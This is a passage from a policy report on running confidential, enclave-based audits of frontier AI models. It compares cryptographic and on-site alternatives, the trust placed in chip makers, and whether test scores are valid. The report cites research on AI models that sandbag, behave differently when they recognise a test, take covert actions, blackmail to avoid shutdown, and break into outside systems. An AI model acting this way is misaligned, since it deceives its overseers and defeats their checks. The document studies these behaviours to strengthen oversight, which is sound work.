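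Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, word probabilities, and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission.

The code names enclaves as protection against theft. Its security appendix calls for developers to protect unreleased weights during use by "implementing confidential computing as appropriate", with attested hardware. The sections on evaluators contain no such provision. But a developer that follows the appendix will own much of the equipment needed for an enclave audit and have staff who know how to run it.

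An enclave could also help make evaluations reproducible, as the code requires, because a regulator could run the same measured program again and compare the scores.

The code doesn't settle how deep an evaluator's access should be. Charnock and colleagues match its three standards of appropriate practice to levels of access, treating black-box access as current best practice, grey-box access as the state of the art, and white-box access as a "more innovative" method. They suggest white-box access under certain conditions, including that privacy-preserving tools can support it. If they are right, better enclaves would increase the access that regulators can reasonably expect.

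### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

Government testing in the US and UK depends mainly on the developer's consent. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its US counterpart, CAISSI, tested models before release and made voluntary agreements with developers. CAISSI's research agreement with OpenMined, described earlier, doesn't bind any developer.

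President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as creating a voluntary regime for examining frontier models before their public release. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review window, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the final order cut it to 30 days. A regulator and a developer that have never used an enclave together could spend much of that time agreeing on the code to run in it.

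On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work.

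The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't mention enclaves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore use an enclave for part of the external assessment, but the auditor has to examine whether the company's controls work, and a model's test score wouldn't show that.

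NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) states that no law requires third-party evaluations, though this may overlook state legislation such as Illinois's SB 315. Under a state audit law, an attested score could help an auditor certify a claim about a model's answers, but would be little use for a claim about how the company handles incidents.

### Working through the developer's own systems

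The easiest alternative to set up is an API whose developer promises not to log prompts. The evaluator can start as soon as it has an account, and the developer doesn't have to move its weights or approve any code. This may be good enough for prompts that the evaluator can replace.

An enclave wouldn't fix the short deadlines that evaluators often face. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release but got only four. According to the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. An evaluator with four days would need an enclave program that both sides had approved well before the model was ready.

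Supervised work on the developer's premises allows much deeper access without moving the weights. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including screened staff, escorts, document review rooms, and temporary accounts that expire automatically. The auditor can look at internal signals, follow up a surprising result, and ask an engineer about it the same day.

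These visits take up a lot of the developer's staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may have nobody experienced in running them. An auditor that visits several developers might also carry ideas from one to another, even without copying any files. On-site work also puts the auditor's own secrets at risk, because the prompts run on the developer's machines and the escorts may see what the auditor is looking for.

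Embedded evaluators stay inside the company for longer. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have access similar to an employee's. According to NPR, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and neither firm addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

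The European Commission has stricter rules for the experts it appoints to evaluate models. It must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with another AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission would therefore have to consider Accenture's relationship with Anthropic before appointing Accenture. Non-profits can also have milder conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

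An embedded evaluator and an enclave could work well together. The enclave would run the secret test, and the evaluator would check that the public servers use the same weights, system prompts, safety filters and routing rules.

### The RUSI framework

The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues, which listed the risks given earlier, has a framework that can help a developer choose protections for outside evaluators. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk, based on research, public incidents and expert consultations. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The table shows part of the matrix.

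| Kind of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Using the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

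The framework lists enclaves among its technical controls for theft and accidental exposure, the two risks it rates highest for an evaluator who reads the model's internals. It makes the developer responsible for providing the enclave. An enclave could also limit the damage from fine-tuning, because the altered copy of the model would disappear when the enclave shut down.

Some of the other controls would expose the auditor's test to the developer. The framework recommends logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft, and checking their query patterns to stop evaluators from working out how to rebuild the model. Its seven categories of risk don't include a developer learning the evaluator's prompts. A regulator with secret prompts could ask to use a pre-approved enclave program instead of the session logs.

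Hurel and colleagues want evaluators, developers and policymakers to agree on terms for levels of access and on practices for granting, monitoring and ending it. They also propose collecting evidence from real evaluations to correct the ratings. This would be valuable because there is still little public evidence of harm from evaluators' access, and some of the risks in the matrix are theoretical.

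### Proofs without trusted hardware

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that an enclave places in chip makers and guards. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A developer could publish a commitment C to its weights W, run the model on a prompt x, and return the answer y with a proof that it knows W and a random number r for which:

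C = H(r || W) and y = f(W, x)

Here f is the model's computation, including the settings and any seed used to choose tokens. The auditor checks the proof against C, x and y without seeing the weights. A developer that ran a different model would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof. The method works on any computer, so opening the server and recording its memory traffic wouldn't help a developer forge a result.

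The proof takes far longer to produce than the answer. zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion weights. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proofs for 1,000 answers would take about ten days.

The trillion-weight model in the earlier example is about 77 times as large. If the running time grew in proportion, the same audit would take more than two years on one such machine, or about eight days on 100 of them. This rough estimate relies on a two-year-old measurement, and newer systems may be faster. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably had to become more efficient on large computations before anyone could rely on them at scale. The enclave measurements since then are much closer to what an audit needs.

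A more basic problem is that the developer still has to run the model on the prompts, so it can read them. The proof protects the weights and shows which model answered, but it doesn't keep the test prompts secret. It would suit random checks on a public service better, because the developer already knows the prompts there.

Other cryptographic methods can also hide the prompts. With homomorphic encryption, the developer computes on encrypted prompts and returns an encrypted answer that only the auditor can open. With secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a meaningless share of every number. For instance, a value of 7 might be split into 19 on one computer and −12 on another.

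In secure multiparty computation, each computer can add its shares locally, but multiplying two secret values usually requires the computers to exchange messages. A trillion-weight model that uses all its weights performs about a trillion multiplications for every token, so this approach is impractical at that size for now. Homomorphic encryption also adds far too much computation for a frontier model.

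The table compares the main options for a test with secret prompts.

| Method | What the developer can learn | What the auditor can learn | Main cost | Depth of access | Whom each side has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with a no-logging promise | The prompts, if it breaks its promise | The answers | Low | Usually black-box | The auditor trusts the developer |
| Supervised work on site | Much of the test | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Staff time and security checks | Up to white-box | Each side trusts the other with what it sees |
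| Embedded evaluators | Probably any test they run on its systems | Much of what employees see | Evaluators' time over months | Up to white-box, plus records and staff | The developer trusts their discretion; the regulator trusts their independence |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The prompts | The answers, and that the committed weights produced them | About 15 minutes per inference for a 13-billion-weight model in 2024 | Black-box | The auditor trusts the developer with the prompts |
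| Homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation | Only what the protocol releases | Only what the protocol releases | Too high for a frontier model | Black-box in practice | Both trust the mathematics and software; with shared secrets, also that the computers' owners don't collude |
| Enclave | Only the agreed output | Only the agreed output | Code review, suitable hardware and some lost speed | Black-box in the pilots; deeper in tests on public models | Both trust the chip makers and whoever can open the machine |

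### Does an enclave widen access or narrow it?

Supporters argue that an enclave removes a developer's best reason to refuse an audit. Charnock and colleagues identify two main obstacles to deeper access: the risk of leaks and the demands on the developer's staff. An enclave reduces the risk of leaks, and may also reduce the demands on staff once both sides have approved a reusable program. A developer that still refused would have to give another reason, which a regulator or journalist could examine.

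This argument assumes that AI companies keep evaluators out because they fear leaks. That is probably true sometimes, especially when evaluators ask for gradients or activations. But SecureBio's lost day with Astra seems to have had more to do with scheduling and bargaining power. An enclave would remove leaks as an excuse for refusing access, but that does little for an evaluator that can't insist on an answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would require legal mandates.

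Critics worry that a sealed test could replace a wider audit. A developer could offer an enclave, pass the test, publish the signed score, and decline to open its records. The public, impressed by the cryptography, might assume that the auditor had inspected the company. A proper audit may also need to cover the company's internal-only models, its security, its training methods, and how its managers make safety decisions.

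A sealed test in an enclave could measure whether a model has the skills for an attack like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But an investigator would have to read logs and talk to staff to find out why OpenAI's monitoring didn't stop the break-in. An enclave also can't show whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The critics' concern is more serious where audits are voluntary, because the developer can choose which parts to accept. The Commission can demand an enclave test and still use its other powers to obtain documents and access to the developer's systems. In the US or UK, the agreement should also list the records, interviews and follow-up tests the auditor needs. If the developer accepts only the enclave test, the auditor should say in its report that it tested a model but did not audit the company.

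### Where an enclave adds most and least

An enclave is most useful when the test questions are dangerous or classified and the result can be short. A government with secret questions about biological weapons can't safely send them through a developer's API or take them to the developer's offices. It may not want to hold the developer's weights either. An enclave on a machine that both sides guard would let the government put its questions to the model and release only a score. The government should keep its most sensitive questions off any machine that the developer alone controls.

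An enclave also suits tests that an auditor will repeat. The auditor and developer can take weeks to review a program, then run it on every new version of a model without exposing the prompts each time. If several developers accepted the same program, a regulator could also compare their scores. Narrow white-box tests can be repeated this way if the program reduces the model's internal signals to a few numbers.

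An enclave is less useful for exploratory work, where the auditor doesn't know what to look for until the first results come in. On-site or embedded evaluators can change their plans more easily and can ask the people who built the system for help. An enclave is also a poor fit for agents that need live internet access.

An enclave adds almost nothing to a test with public questions, unless the auditor needs deep access to secret weights or proof of which model ran. It also doesn't help much with reviews of security practices, incident reports or training decisions, because the evidence is mostly in documents and people's memories. If the weights are public, a regulator can instead download the model and test it with secret questions on its own secured computer.

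## What must both sides still trust?

An enclave audit replaces much of the trust between developer and auditor with trust in the companies that made the machine. *Kettle* describes a root of trust as the components that users must assume are correct because they can't check any further down. On current hardware, those components come from Intel or AMD for the main processor and from NVIDIA for the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell system needs signed evidence from both Intel and NVIDIA, so a failure at either company could undermine the audit.

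### What the chip makers control

Enclave makers certify the keys that sign attestation reports. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the technology, says that only the secrets fused into an AMD chip can produce its signing key. But AMD may have a copy of those secrets. Sakurai writes that enclave makers can certify a signing key because they know either the key or the secret behind it.

A dishonest maker could therefore sign a false report in the name of the processor both sides had inspected. Someone who stole the maker's certificate keys could vouch for a fake enclave on an ordinary computer, with the same result as stealing the attestation keys described earlier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from doing this together, though it wouldn't necessarily let them read an enclave that was already running.

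Guards at the machine offer a fairly good defence. The two sides can deliver their keys over a cable plugged directly into the server, so someone who forges a report elsewhere doesn't receive the keys.

Malicious firmware is harder to stop. NVIDIA could sign a version of its closed GPU firmware that copies the weights out of protected memory, and add that version to its approved list. The attestation report would correctly identify the firmware as approved, so it wouldn't reveal the copying. The two sides could insist on a widely used release that came out before anyone planned the audit, but this doesn't help if the weakness is in the chip itself.

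The chain can also include companies that neither side has thought about. Gu and colleagues found that in some NVIDIA systems, a controller made by Microchip checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU's own security processor starts.

A maker can also stop an audit without learning any secrets. NVIDIA's verification process checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the GPU's certificates, and fails if it has. The two sides could save the service's response beforehand and rely on that, but they might miss a later revocation prompted by a stolen key.

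A government could compel a maker to do any of these things, possibly in secret. The attacks described earlier exploited flaws without a maker's help, so they provide little evidence of how likely such compulsion is.

### When the makers answer to another government

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. This hardly matters when a US agency audits a US developer, because the government that could compel the chip makers is the agency's own. It matters more when the European Commission audits an American developer, because the developer, the chip makers and probably the cloud company are all subject to the US government, which may want the developer to pass. The Commission risks exposing its prompts and getting an inaccurate score, while the developer takes on little new risk.

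The US government would probably not risk NVIDIA's foreign sales just to read ordinary test questions. It might value classified European questions about cyberattacks more, particularly if they revealed which weaknesses Europe knew about.

An audit between rival states would be much harder to arrange. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and switched off remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors (Fortune, 2025). US legislators were considering tracking requirements for chips, and NVIDIA called such features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

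None of this shows that the H20 has a backdoor. But an audit requires both governments to believe the hardware is safe, and China publicly doubted the safety of chips meant for ordinary commercial use. A Chinese developer loading its best model into an American enclave would have more to lose than the buyers of those chips. Using Chinese chips instead would give the American side the same worry.

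### Ways to spread the trust

*Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) points out that a single enclave concentrates trust in one machine and its manufacturer. Repeating the audit on another maker's hardware makes the result harder to forge but a leak of the weights more likely. If each maker independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are, which forging both scores would require, is 0.01², or 0.01%. A leak requires compromising only one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If one government can compel both makers, the two failures are no longer independent, and most of the benefit disappears.

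This remedy is barely available for GPUs. The two sides can swap an Intel processor for an AMD one, but both runs would still use NVIDIA's GPUs. AMD launched its MI400 GPUs in July 2026 and promises "advanced security" (AMD, 2026), which may or may not include a confidential mode suitable for an audit. Google runs an attested service on its own AI chips, but it also develops models.

Open hardware designs let outsiders inspect part of what they now take on trust. Caliptra is a small security block that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and storage devices. It measures firmware, gives the chip an identity and supports attestation. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the circuit design and firmware are public, and outside reviewers have audited them. Its founders, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. OpenTitan,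 a similar project that Google helped start, has an open design for a complete security chip.

Neither project publishes the design of the rest of the processor. A chip with Caliptra could still have a flaw in its memory encryption, and a public design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. The maker still has to certify each chip's identity. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* lists GPUs among Caliptra's intended uses, but the CHIPS Alliance presentation doesn't name a GPU that contains it.

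Using an independent verifier avoids relying on one that may be biased or careless, such as one run by the developer's cloud business. *TrustMee* (2026) describes a verifier that can handle several makers' hardware by running the checking software for each type of enclave in its own sandbox. Faulty checking software can still give wrong results for its own platform, and the verifier's operator has to decide whose software to accept. No verifier can detect a false report signed with a hardware maker's genuine key.

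Verifiers still lack complete rules for large GPU systems. A talk on the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covers attesting a whole Vera Rubin rack, with dozens of GPUs, processors and switches, as one system. Its summary lists inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy among the problems.

Splitting a key protects against one dishonest custodian. Suppose the developer encrypts its weights with a key K. It gives one custodian a random string K₁ of the same length, and the other K₂ = K ⊕ K₁, where ⊕ gives 1 at each position where the two strings differ and 0 elsewhere. Neither share alone reveals anything about K. Each custodian releases its share only after making its own check, and the enclave combines the shares to recover K.

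Splitting the key between two custodians works with today's GPUs because the shares are ordinary data. But the enclave must have the whole key to decrypt the weights, so a chip with a hidden weakness still exposes them. If both custodians rely on the same maker's certificates, one forged report will fool both, so one of them should also require confirmation from the guards at the machine.

### Does the score mean anything?

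Even with perfect hardware, a badly designed test gives a misleading score. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Solving Mathematical Olympiad problems, for instance, does not show that a model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluation results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

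Tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't want, have drawn particular criticism. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options. They defended this as a way to show what a model can do. An enclave could run that experiment exactly as written, but the result would be no better as evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone.

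There is also no agreed standard for writing the tests. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published best practices for automated evaluations, but they don't cover how evaluators should write their own tests.

A developer can also improve a score without making the model safer, even if it never sees the prompts. Gasser (2026) argues in *AI's Measurement Trap* that developers and their models learn what evaluators look for, so measured behaviour drifts away from behaviour in use. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally dangerous variants of a model, each expected to give 400 dangerous answers, with random variation of about 15. The lowest-scoring variant would typically score about 371 by luck alone. A public log of every attempt would reveal this, and the auditor could also retest the chosen variant with fresh prompts.

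### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts.

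A model's awareness that it is being evaluated may not appear in its written reasoning. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of this awareness in the model's internal state at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to be able to test models with this awareness suppressed. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the o3 experiment supports its request.

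A model can also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers designed prompts that led models to reason about being tested and then choose wrong answers. The experiment shows that models can sandbag, but gives little evidence of how often they would without such prompts. If a model sandbagged in an audit for dangerous skills, the enclave would sign a misleadingly low score.

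*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recalling a known benchmark from training as one way models recognise a test. Secret prompts prevent this because the model has never seen them, but it can still recognise a test if a question seems artificial or its usual tools are missing.

An enclave could help measure the effect. The approved program could run the 1,000 prompts twice, once normally and once with the model's internal signals of evaluation awareness suppressed, and release both scores. Together, the scores would carry at most 20 bits of information. If they differed widely, the regulator would have reason not to rely on the normal score. Similar scores would be weaker evidence that the normal score is reliable, because the suppression might not have worked.

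### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluators' results useful now that leading AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. Usefulness depends partly on when the tests take place. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by trying to corrupt its successor.

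An enclave could test earlier versions of the model with the same approved program, and the developer would risk less than if it handed over the weights each time. But someone would have to know those versions existed and be able to insist on testing them.

### Who checks the auditor?

Keeping test questions secret protects the test, but it also makes a bad auditor harder to detect. The public can't see whether the questions were relevant, or whether the grader mistook harmless answers for dangerous ones. The developer can't easily dispute a score based on prompts it isn't allowed to read. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that because evaluation results decide whether a system is deployed, others must be able to audit the test questions, the thresholds and the grading. Publishing the questions would be the simplest way to allow this, but Bucknall and colleagues warn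 that results are also hard to trust when evaluators have no privacy from the developer.

Outsiders already have trouble checking claims about frontier models. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*) that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems, no outsider could reproduce or verify what had happened. Government testing can be just as opaque. Marcus (2026) describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* a US framework for testing frontier models whose contents almost nobody knows. The government released 132 pages after a records request and a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy, but he thinks they reveal very little.

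A second auditor could check the first auditor's work without making the prompts public. It would read the questions under a confidentiality agreement and regrade a random sample of the answers inside a secure environment. A sample of 100 would miss every error less than 1% of the time if 50 of the 1,000 marks were wrong, and about 12% of the time if 20 were wrong. The first auditor could also publish its grading rules, the hash of its prompt file before the test, and some retired prompts afterwards. Anyone could then judge the quality of those prompts and, if the auditor had hashed each prompt separately, confirm that they were part of the test.

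The table shows what each claim about the example audit depends on. A failure might stay hidden for years, especially if a thief copied the weights and used them quietly.

| Claim | Who or what it depends on | What would expose a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The weights did not leak | The chip makers, whoever can open the machine, the code reviewers and the limits on output | A copy of the model appearing elsewhere; a broken seal or added hardware; a newly published flaw in the chip |
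| The prompts did not leak | All of the above, plus the auditor's own staff and computers | The model doing much better on the old prompts than on new ones of similar difficulty |
| This code ran | The makers' signing keys and firmware, the verifier and a reproducible build | A rebuild that gives a different measurement; a report signed while the machine was off; a second maker's hardware giving a clearly different score |
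| This is the deployed model | The developer, and whoever compares the public service with the committed weights | Failed random inspections; a mismatch with the production weights; a whistleblower |
| The score means what it says | The auditor's questions and grading, and a model that neither sandbags nor behaves differently under test | A second auditor's regrading; a different score with evaluation awareness suppressed; dangerous behaviour in public use |
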